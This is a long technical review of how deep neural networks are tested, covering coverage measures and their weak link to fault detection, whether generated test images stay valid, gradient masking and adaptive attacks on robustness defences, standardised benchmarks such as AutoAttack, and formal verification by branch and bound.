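- Surprise coverage measures how much an input differs from the training data in the network's internal activity. One version takes the distance from the input to the nearest training example with the predicted label, and divides it by the distance from that example to the nearest one of another class. Distances of 3 and 4 give a score of 0.75. If the tester divides scores from 0 to 2 into four equal buckets, inputs scoring 0.75 and 1.7 fall into two of them, so coverage is 50%.
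- NLC (short for "Neural Coverage"), which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, has no thresholds or sections. It uses the variance of each neuron's output, which is the average squared distance from its mean, and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far they rise and fall together. For each layer, it adds the absolute values of all the entries in the table of variances and covariances and divides by the square of the number of neurons. It then adds up the layers. Two neurons with variances of 4 and a covariance of 1 score (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5.

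The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes other measures, which count combinations of neurons within a layer or paths through several layers. The computation these require grows quickly. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, and each pair has four on-off states, so there are about 2 million combinations to cover. For groups of three, there are over 1.3 billion. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) had to leave such measures out of their study of coverage in language models, *Antidote or Placebo?*, because of the computation required.

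### Is it the coverage or the search?

Ma and colleagues supported their coverage measures by showing that adding adversarial examples to a test suite usually raised coverage. But adding harmless inputs can raise it too. Ren and colleagues compared the two effects in models including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They altered letters or words in 5,000 correctly classified texts, once with attacks that changed the model's answer and once with similar edits that didn't. In models of Llama-2's type, adding the harmlessly edited texts raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points, and adding the adversarial ones raised it by 22.1.

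Across all measures and model types, adversarial texts raised coverage only about 0.3 points more than harmless ones. Many differences were statistically significant, but they were too small to help a tester distinguish a test suite full of errors from one with none.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, had already suggested why. Coverage measures divide a network's internal activity into many small regions. Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout these regions, while natural inputs were very sparse. A search that reaches a new region may well find an adversarial example there, but it could also have found one in a region already covered. They concluded that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial inputs.

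Their experiments were preliminary, but they also included natural inputs. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) reports that they found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of its inputs that the network misclassified. DeepXplore's results fit this finding, since it found fewer differences with its coverage term than without it.

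Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link on a much larger scale. They added a term to PGD and to the Carlini–Wagner attack that evens out the activity within a layer, which raises neuron coverage. They varied the term's weight, the layers it applied to and the attack settings to build 2,095 test suites for six classifiers and two steering networks. They calculated 64 correlations between a suite's coverage and how often its images fooled the network. Only 2 were strongly positive, and 33 were negative.

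They infer that raising coverage is likely to harm fault detection. Only about half of the correlations were negative, so it seems safer to conclude that there is no consistent relationship. The design is also likely to cause some harm, because an attack that has to even out the neurons' activity has less freedom to raise the loss. The study is strong evidence against adding coverage to an attack as a second goal, but weaker evidence about test suites built in other ways, such as by collecting photographs.

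Yang and colleagues used four image datasets to replicate a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues. The attacks PGD and FGSM caused significantly more misclassifications than the coverage-guided fuzzer DeepHunter (p < 0.001). This comparison can't isolate the effect of coverage, because DeepHunter also mutates images at random, while the attacks follow a gradient.

Another of their experiments isolates the effect of coverage. They divided DeepHunter's failing images into those that raised coverage and those that didn't, and retrained networks on each group. The retrained networks did not differ significantly on any of eleven quality measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it should have shown a difference if the images that raised coverage were much more useful for retraining.

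Pavlitskaya and colleagues looked for the same benefit in YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around people in crowded scenes. They counted an altered image as a bug if the network's detection score fell to 60% or less of its score on the original (30% in some runs). They retrained the network on these bugs, sometimes accepting only images that also had higher coverage than their originals. When the bugs came from natural changes such as brightness shifts and cropping, the score on adversarial images improved by 60.3% on average with the coverage condition and 63.5% without it. When the bugs were adversarial, the score improved by 63.5% with the condition and 67.2% without it.

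These differences don't show that the condition is harmful. Only two networks in each group were retrained without it, and in the first group those two improved by 58.3% and 68.6%, a wider gap than the one between the averages. The condition also used an unusual measure of coverage. It compared each altered image only with its own original, so an image passed if it activated more neurons than the original did, even if earlier tests had already covered all of them.

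### Coverage and robustness

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether networks with higher coverage are harder to fool. They trained 25 networks on digits and CIFAR-10, attacked each in three ways, and retrained it on each set of adversarial examples, which made 100 networks in all. One of their robustness measures, the CLEVER score, estimates how large a change must be to flip the label. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank the networks in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

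Neuron coverage correlated negatively with the CLEVER robustness scores (τ between −0.16 and −0.29), so networks with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust. Most of the other coverage measures had no significant correlation with robustness. The coverage measures mostly correlated with one another, except for the two based on boundaries, so a tester who computes several may learn little more than by computing one.

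In this first comparison, Dong and colleagues ran the same standard test set on every network, so the differences in coverage came from the networks, and the result isn't direct evidence about test suites. Their second comparison is more relevant. They measured how much the adversarial examples raised each network's coverage and how much more robust the network became after retraining on them. The only significant correlation was negative, for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10. They suggest that retraining is unlike fixing a bug because it can in effect produce a new network.

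### Does coverage measure variety?

Coverage could still be useful if it led testers to more varied failures, even without increasing their number. Xie and colleagues argue that a fuzzer without coverage feedback keeps many seeds that add nothing new, and that mutants of these seeds outnumber the interesting ones in the queue.

Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage reflects variety in a suite of texts. They compared 5,000 different texts with two other suites, one of the same size and one larger, each made by slightly editing a small sample of those texts. If coverage reflects variety, it should be highest for the different texts and lowest for the smaller edited suite. This order held in 26 of 33 combinations of coverage measure and model. Most of the exceptions involved NLC or low thresholds, at which nearly every neuron was already active.

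Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object to this kind of test because a suite of near-copies isn't always less varied. They made noisy copies of 100 CIFAR-10 images until they had as many images as the full test set, then compared the distributions of neuron activity for the two sets. The difference was about 0.00008 when the 100 originals were representative of the full set, and 0.011, more than 100 times as large, when they all came from one cluster of similar images. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of originals. But the study measures variety by the network's activity, and most people would still call 10,000 different photographs more varied than 100 photographs copied with noise.

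A second test by Ren and colleagues avoids this dispute. They compared suites containing one class of text with equally large suites containing two, and coverage followed the expected order in 30 of 33 cases. Coverage reassuringly detects this basic difference, though a tester with labelled data could simply count the classes.

Trying to maximise coverage can also make the network's predictions less varied. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage pushed images towards those classes. They calculated 64 correlations between coverage and how evenly the predictions were spread over the classes. Only 3 were strongly positive, and 21 were negative.

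### Can a better measure solve the problem?

These results might be due to flaws in the measures used rather than in the idea of measuring coverage. Yuan and colleagues took this view when they designed NLC. They set out eight requirements for a measure, including that it use continuous outputs, account for how neurons vary together, and need no settings chosen by hand. By their analysis, only NLC met all eight.

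Kim and colleagues argue that NLC has a more basic flaw, which is that adding tests to a suite can lower its score. Coverage should never fall when tests are added, because the earlier tests have still been run. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, so the larger suite gets a lower score.

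In practice, Ren and colleagues found that adding adversarial texts lowered the original version of NLC for every model and attack they tried. For T5, it fell from 0.188 to between 0.154 and 0.167.

Yuan and colleagues had anticipated the problem and proposed updating the score only when a new test raises it. The same tests can then get different scores depending on their order. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and stays there, because +5 and −5 would lower it. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5.

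To measure this effect on real data, Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times for each of three networks. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. A developer comparing two test suites could easily mistake a difference of that size for a real improvement.

They also found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total score in every network, so the NLC score depends little on the other layers. They recommend reporting each layer's score separately. Two of the researchers, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had earlier proposed a rival measure, surprise coverage, but their objection rests on arithmetic that anyone can check.

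Kim and colleagues argue more broadly that coverage and the ability to find faults are different things. Yuan and colleagues had treated images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the label as poor tests, and took NLC's low score for them as a point in its favour. Kim and colleagues made 101 deliberately faulty versions of a network and checked how many each suite exposed. The ordinary test images exposed 44, and images with such weak changes exposed 46. The difference is small, but it shows that these images can't be assumed to be poor tests.

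In Ren and colleagues' tests, causal coverage responded to errors more clearly than the other newer measures. It counts the connections between neurons where the test data show a statistical dependence. In models of Llama-2's type, adversarial texts raised it by 0.6 percentage points and harmless edits by 0.1. The gap was narrower in the other two types of model, at 1.0 versus 0.7 points in one and 0.6 versus 0.5 in the other.

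### Guiding a search, comparing suites and deciding when to stop

NLC's flaws matter less when coverage only guides a search, because a fuzzer just needs a rule for which mutants to keep. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could be useful for this. But Vekariya and colleagues' comparison of seven coverage measures suggests that using a more sophisticated measure improves fuzzing little. All seven led to similar final coverage and similar gains in robustness after retraining, although their running times differed enormously.

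On CIFAR-100, fuzzers guided by k-multisection coverage or neuron coverage scored lower on those same measures than a fuzzer guided by latent space class dispersion, the fastest of the seven measures. The fuzzer guided by k-multisection coverage reached 75.8% on that measure, compared with 79.8% for the one guided by class dispersion. For neuron coverage, the figures were 63.1% and 66.2%. Perhaps fuzzers guided by the stricter measures discard mutants that would have led to new activity after another change or two.

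All of these runs used some measure, so the study can't show how much any measure improves on keeping mutants at random. Xie, Chen and colleagues found more errors with guided fuzzers than with an unguided one, which suggests a benefit, but their comparison covers only one small digit network. In language models, Ren and colleagues found that coverage guidance produced only slightly more adversarial texts (their abstract puts the increase at 4.56% and their introduction at 3.35%). A tester who wants to fuzz a network should therefore use a measure that takes little compute.

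Coverage can also help testers roughly compare the variety of two test suites on the same network, but it doesn't indicate which suite finds more faults. On traffic signs, Vekariya and colleagues found that the ordinary test set reached 84.7% distance-based surprise coverage, and the network classified 99.69% of those images correctly. The sets of fuzzed images reached only 45% to 61%, even though the network had misclassified every image in them.

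Of the uses of neuron coverage, deciding when to stop testing has the least support. A low score shows that testing is incomplete, because some neurons or output ranges have not been tested, but a high score may only mean that the measure is easy to satisfy. Ren and colleagues ran 5,000 ordinary texts through BERT, which classified all of them correctly. The texts activated 100% of its neurons at a threshold of 0.25 and 83% at 0.75. They reached 99.6% k-multisection coverage with ten sections per neuron, but only 49.6% boundary coverage, so whether testing seemed complete would depend on the measure used.

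## Are the generated inputs valid tests?

The failures a tool reports are evidence against the network only if the images are fair tests. A fair test meets three conditions: the image could occur where people use the network, a person can still recognise what it shows, and its correct label is the one the oracle expects. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the network's domain. The paper separates validity from realism, so a digitally altered dog can look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal.

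The third condition is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a tool starts with a handwritten 4 and closes the gap at the top until people read the digit as a 9. Many people write 9s this way, and anyone can read the digit, so the image meets the first two conditions. The network correctly classifies it as a 9, but the tool compares this output with the original label, 4, and reports a fault.

### What people saw in the images

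Riccio and Tonella tested five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the numbers inside a generative model, which then produces a new image. DeepJanus turns a digit into an outline, moves the outline's control points and redraws the digit. Riccio and Tonella modified DeepXplore to test a single network, so, like the other generators, it relied on the original label.

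Each tool produced 100 misclassified handwritten digits and 100 misclassified house numbers, all meant to show a 5. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 misclassified ImageNet pictures of pizza. A group of 220 assessors judged the 1,080 images, with two people judging each image. They chose a label or said that the image showed nothing from the domain.

The two assessors agreed on the validity of 914 images and judged 819 of them (90%) valid. The share of valid images that kept their original label was much lower. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of images that people found valid, and the second is the share of those that kept their label.

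| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

Sinvad's house-number images are the clearest case of the problem with the 4 and the 9. People recognised 90% of them as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, so the network was right not to classify the rest as 5s.

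Some of the losses on house numbers may be due to the photographs, which are small and hard to read. The assessors disagreed about the validity of 134 of the 500 images, and they did not label unmodified house numbers for comparison. But DeepXplore kept 79% of its labels on the same kind of photograph, so Sinvad and DeepJanus themselves are probably the main cause of their very low figures.

### Can a program check validity?

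Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. A VAE usually rebuilds images badly if they differ from its training data, so the validators reject images with a large reconstruction error. Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people 78% of the time, which they consider a good match.

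That seems generous, because a program that accepted every image would have agreed with the assessors on 90% of them. Of the 95 images that the assessors rejected, DAIV also rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29. On DeepXplore's digits, both validators rejected most of the 75 valid images and accepted all 18 invalid ones, perhaps because a nearly blank image is easy to reconstruct.

The validators measure whether an image resembles the training data, not whether it is meaningful. The original handwritten digits have a black background, so a little grey noise can make a validator reject a legible digit. ImageNet is so varied that the VAEs could reconstruct every generated picture, including some that people found meaningless. Neither validator checks the label, so a well-drawn 9 made from a 4 would pass.

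### Generative models as test generators

Newer generators produce more convincing images, but the correct label can still change. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step. The same evolutionary search mutated the numbers each model turns into an image, for up to 250 rounds, until the classifier's answer changed. Then 364 people judged the resulting images.

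The table covers the runs with larger mutations, each with 100 starting images. It lists how many failures each run found, how many of these failures people considered valid, and how many of the valid ones also kept their label.

| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99, 73, 36 | 96, 67, 42 | 87, 35, 12 |
| House numbers | 66, 26, 8 | 83, 30, 15 | 95, 22, 4 |
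| CIFAR-10 | 39, 12, 4 | 69, 22, 5 | 87, 54, 37 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 14, 14, 9 | 85, 71, 23 | 87, 82, 46 |
| ImageNet pizzas | 25, 20, 15 | 99, 86, 44 | 73, 73, 63 |

Only 363 of the 1,104 failures, about a third, were valid and kept their label. The others include images on which the two assessors disagreed. Ranking the generators by raw failures would be misleading, because on house numbers the diffusion model found the most failures but the fewest usable ones.

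Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence across all the models that larger mutations made images less valid or changed more labels. The usable share was 38% with small mutations and 33% with large ones. But for the diffusion model on house numbers, failures rose from 66 to 95 with large mutations, while usable failures fell from 15 to 4.

Giving the generator a class doesn't guarantee that the image will show that class. The GAN received "teddy bear" as an input throughout the search, but people saw a teddy bear in only 23 of its 71 valid images.

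One remedy is to keep the generator close to its typical output. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied truncation, which pulls the list of numbers behind an image, w, towards the average list, w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

If a number is 5, its average is 1, and ψ is 0.6, truncation moves the number to 1 + 0.6 × (5 − 1) = 3.4. A lower ψ makes the images more typical and less varied.

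For each setting, Merabishvili and colleagues collected 25 images that changed a classifier's answer, and two annotators judged whether each was still a valid example of its original class. On handwritten digits, the annotators accepted 11 of the 25 images without truncation and 20 at ψ = 0.6. Diversity, measured as the average perceptual distance between accepted images, fell from 0.194 to 0.152. On CIFAR-10, the number accepted rose from 13 to 17, and diversity fell from 0.424 to 0.383. With only 25 images per setting, small differences, such as 20 at ψ = 0.6 against 17 at ψ = 0.5, mean little.

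They also tried lowering ψ only as far as each starting image needed. On handwritten digits, this produced 15 accepted failures from 161 starting images, whereas a fixed ψ of 0.6 produced 20 from 455. Adjusting ψ per image also gave the highest diversity on digits, 0.252. On CIFAR-10, it had hardly any advantage over no truncation.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, a tool that follows the classifier's gradient back through a diffusion model and penalises large pixel changes. In a study with 20 respondents, HyNeA's ImageNet pictures kept their label in 79% of judgements, compared with 29% for Mimicry, a GAN-based tool, and 46% for GIFTbench, which also uses diffusion. The GIFTbench figure comes from only four pictures. Respondents also rated HyNeA's pictures the most realistic, at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to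 1, compared with 0.39 for Mimicry and 0.44 for GIFTbench.

### When the network should have changed its answer

The errors described so far make a network look worse than it is. A network can also look better than it is when a change to the input alters the correct label but the network gives the same answer as before. An oracle that requires an unchanged answer counts this as a success.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) deliberately made such images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. To alter an 8, for example, their program slightly rotates and shifts training images of other digits and picks the one closest to the 8, perhaps a 3. It then copies some of the pixels that differ from that image into the 8. The attack succeeds if at least 70% of human judges agree on a new label.

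The program succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, and in those it changed an average of 26 of the 784 pixels. When it could change every pixel by up to 0.4, it succeeded on 37 of 100. Working by hand within the same limit, one of the researchers changed the label of 88% of 50 digits.

Networks trained to resist attacks matched the human judges less often on these images than an ordinary network did. On the successful images with few changed pixels, the ordinary network matched the judges 80% of the time, compared with 56% for a network trained against PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.3 and 27% for one trained against L2 attacks. On successful images made within an L∞ budget of 0.3, the ordinary network matched the judges 33% of the time, and the network trained for that budget never did.

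Even a formal proof doesn't prevent this. Another network came with a proof that it would give at least 87% of test digits their original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 50 digits altered by hand, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the original labels still apply after the change.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the dataset makes this possible. Its digits are so clean, upright and well centred that a network can rely on crude clues, such as the number of bright pixels, which is fairly predictive of an 8. Small changes barely affect such a clue, even when they turn the 8 into something else. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem, but networks trained to resist large pixel changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

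The problem also affects photographs when the changes stay within a commonly used limit. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 classifier with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. From a small human study of the images that fooled it, they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label, so people would score only about 90% on this test. The share of such images may be lower for ordinary classifiers, because attacks on robust networks produce changes that are more likely to fool people too.

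### What the safeguards cost

A tight norm budget usually keeps the original label correct, but no norm can do so perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues show that replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple can change an image by the same L2 distance as noise that nobody notices. They also prove that a distance measure that always matched human labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because a program could use it to classify any image by finding the nearest labelled example.

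The norm budget also rules out most changes in lighting, angle and weather. Attacks without one can cover more of these conditions, but people notice the changes. *SCOOTER* (2025) tested three attacks that alter colours and three that use diffusion models with 346 participants, and none of the six produced imperceptible changes. An image with a visible change can still be a good test if its label remains correct, but somebody has to check that it does.

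Manual inspection is the most direct check, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* lists it and norm distances among the field's usual methods. But it is slow, and results for one dataset don't carry over to others. Guo and colleagues found that none of DLFuzz's 366 images had changed meaning, but all of these were handwritten digits or ImageNet photographs. Riccio and Tonella's results for those two kinds of image were nearly as good, but half of DLFuzz's valid house-number images no longer matched their original labels. Discarding images on which assessors disagree also removes hard cases, such as dim or blurred pictures, that a network may well encounter in use.

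Majority votes require no human time but work worst on difficult images. If three networks are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 97% of the time. If a fog effect lowers each network's accuracy to 40%, and the networks that err give the same wrong answer, the majority is right only 35% of the time. A vote also can't reject a meaningless image, because an ordinary classifier assigns every image to one of its classes.

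The remaining option is to choose the label first and then generate a matching image, as simulators do. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) starts with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model adds details to the caption without removing the dragonfly, an image generator makes pictures from the new captions, and an object detector discards pictures in which it finds no dragonfly. The program keeps the picture that gives a classifier the highest loss and repeats the process with that picture's caption.

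This covers scene changes too large for a small norm budget. Four ImageNet classifiers averaged 77% accuracy after one round of edits and 24% after three. Networks trained to resist small pixel changes did no better than ordinary ones. Accuracy fell by no more than 1% on generated pictures without the extra details, so the pictures' artificial look doesn't explain the drop.

Some generated pictures are mislabelled even after the detector has checked them. When people checked 699 pictures, they agreed with the detector on 521. The detector had wrongly rejected 99 and wrongly accepted 79, so at least 13% of the pictures it accepted did not show the named object. The share in the finished test sets could be higher, because the program keeps the pictures that classifiers do worst on, and a classifier is unlikely to identify an object that isn't in the picture.

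The generated images can also be unrealistic. A filter removes captions to which a language model assigns too low a probability, but one caption that passed describes a dragonfly on a porcelain teacup, surrounded by tiny orbiting planets. The resulting image may be recognisable and correctly labelled, but the scene could not be photographed in real life.

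## What does a search that finds nothing show?

One valid counterexample refutes the claim that a network is robust. A search that finds none proves much less, because it may have been too weak to find one that exists. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe the same imbalance between attackers, who need one method that works, and defenders, who have to show that no method does. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy. If a network scores 60% under the strongest attack tried, at most 60% of the images are safe from every allowed change, and a better attack may lower the figure.

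### Networks that hide their gradients

Gradient attacks can fail on a network even if it has not become any better at classifying altered images. One way to cause this is to multiply all the network's scores by a large constant, which changes no labels. Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct class a score of 5 and the other class 2. The wrong class then has a probability of 0.047, and the input gradient of the usual loss is proportional to that probability. Multiplying the scores by 100 reduces the probability to about 10⁻¹³⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero for every pixel, so PGD has no direction to follow, although the same adversarial examples still exist.

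Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a published CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. A version of PGD using the standard loss reduced this only to 79.7%. The same attack with a different loss reduced it to 41.2%, so the first search had missed many adversarial examples.

Researchers call this effect gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues identified three common causes in published defences and found a way around each:

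- The defence processes the image in a way that has no useful slope. If it rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, 0.43 and 0.44 both become 0.4, so a small change has no effect. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient as if the rounding had left the image alone.
- The defence adds randomness, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
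- The defence runs the image through a long loop of computation, and the gradient vanishes or explodes along the way. The attacker searches over a different set of variables, chosen so that the loop leaves the resulting images unchanged.

They tried these methods on nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defenders had claimed white-box robustness for all nine but had not proved it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Within the defenders' chosen perturbation budgets, accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. The two defences that did not rely on masked gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

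Gradient masking often leaves signs. FGSM may do better than PGD, or a black-box attack better than a white-box one. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. A larger budget may not help the attack, and even an attack with no limit may fail on some images. But a network that shows none of these signs can still have masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat this list of signs as a conclusive test.

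### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed to break a particular defence, based on how that defence works. Almost no defence papers tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although almost all had already been tested against adaptive attacks. Most were no more robust than an undefended network.

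Their attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Some defenders had also maximised a loss that can be high while the label stays correct, the flaw we saw in DLFuzz's objective. With such a loss, even a perfect optimiser may fail to find an adversarial example.

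One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, outputs of (5.0, 4.1, 4.0) become (5.0, 4.1, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 4.2, the result is (5.0, 0, 4.2), which is a very different input to the next layer. The network's scores therefore change abruptly, and the gradient at one image is a poor guide to the scores nearby.

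The designers of one network reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Croce and Hein attacked the network, one gradient method found no adversarial examples, leaving accuracy at 79.3%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.4%.

No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

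### Standardised searches

An automatic attack can still serve as a minimum test. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack for this purpose. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so nobody can make a network look robust by tuning an attack badly. It counts an image as safe only if all four attacks fail.

Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with large steps, halve them when progress slows, and return to the best point found so far. One uses the standard loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

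−(correct score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 5, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, this is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = −0.75. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −300/400, which is also −0.75. The third attack looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth is Square Attack.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, and the network's designers had used an attack that needed far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' networks fell only slightly, from 47.0% to 44.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.6% to 88.5%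 on digits.

Using a variety of attacks matters more than the strength of any single attack. One CIFAR-10 network was 89.5% accurate under PGD with the standard loss and 0% accurate under PGD with the new loss. Across the 49 networks, PGD with the new loss was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, while each of the other three was at least 59 points behind on some network.

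*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. RobustBench fixes the budgets, for example 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet under L∞. It excludes networks that have zero gradients, have random components or run an optimisation loop on each input, because standard attacks are unreliable on them. It also flags results that may overestimate robustness. Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. For the top CIFAR-10 entry in 2021, an additional attack lowered the accuracy only from 66.58% to 66.56%.

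AutoAttack doesn't show how far its estimate is from the worst case, and it tests only one perturbation budget (ε) at a time. *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) addresses both problems with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which estimate accuracy at every ε. To build an ensemble, a program repeatedly gives more computation to whichever attack improves the combined result most per unit of computation. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the network per image. The researchers chose the ensembles using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others.

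At the standard budgets, the largest ensembles changed measured robustness only a little. Compared with AutoAttack, they lowered average robust accuracy by 1.5 points for L2 and by 0.6 points for L1, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels. The biggest drop was on an ImageNet network under L2, from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under L∞, the most studied norm, AutoAttack was still stronger by 0.2 points.

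The order of the networks changed much more. When the researchers varied ε under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. The network that was most robust to L∞ changes overall came sixteenth under L2. A claim that one network is more robust than another should therefore specify the norm and the range of ε.

The close agreement under L∞ is some evidence that both searches come close to finding the worst case for these networks. But every attack in the new ensembles uses gradients, so they could all miss the same failures in a network that masks its gradients. The researchers acknowledge this limit, which AutoAttack partly avoids by including one attack that doesn't use gradients.

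### What random testing can establish

Random tests can put an upper limit on a different quantity, the average failure rate. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 images independently from some distribution and the network gets all of them right. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the limit is about 3/n for n tests without a failure, so reducing it to 0.01% takes 30,000 tests.

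This holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. Testing a thousand sunny streets and two thousand cloudy ones gives no such limit for snowy ones. The draws must also be independent, which rules out a fuzzer's images because a fuzzer chooses each seed based on the results from earlier ones.

The limit also doesn't apply to inputs chosen to cause a failure. A network that fails on one image in a million will pass 3,000 random tests 99.7% of the time, but an attacker who finds one of those images can use it every time. Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial changes and showed how large the difference in their effects can be.

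SobolBox, an entry in the 2026 verification competition, shows the risk of treating a failed search as a proof. It samples inputs evenly, improves the most promising ones, and reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. On 21 specifications for image generators, the leading tools found 12 counterexamples. SobolBox found ten and gave two wrong answers, presumably by reporting that the other two properties held.

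### Proving that there is no counterexample

A verifier covers every allowed input instead of sampling some, so given enough time it either finds a violation or proves that none exists. Fuzzing a specification, as Zhang and Sui do, can only find violations. Verifiers usually calculate limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer, for the whole set of allowed inputs at once.

Take a network with one input x between 0.9 and 1.1, two ReLU neurons and the output

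y = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose y must stay below 0.15. Interval arithmetic tracks the lowest and highest possible value at each point in the network. Both x − 1 and 1 − x lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 0.1, and y is at most 0.2. This limit is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it allows both neurons to output 0.1 at once, which cannot happen for any single x.

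Splitting the range at x = 1 solves the problem. For x between 0.9 and 1, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 0.1, so y is at most 0.1. For x between 1 and 1.1, the first neuron outputs at most 0.1 and the second outputs 0, so y is again at most 0.1. The two halves cover every allowed input, which proves that y is always below 0.15. If the requirement had been y < 0.05, splitting could not have proved it, because x = 0.9 gives y = 0.1 and would be a counterexample.

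Splitting the problem and calculating limits for each part is called branch and bound. It becomes difficult when there are many parts. Each ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative can double the number of parts, so 30 such neurons can produce over a billion.

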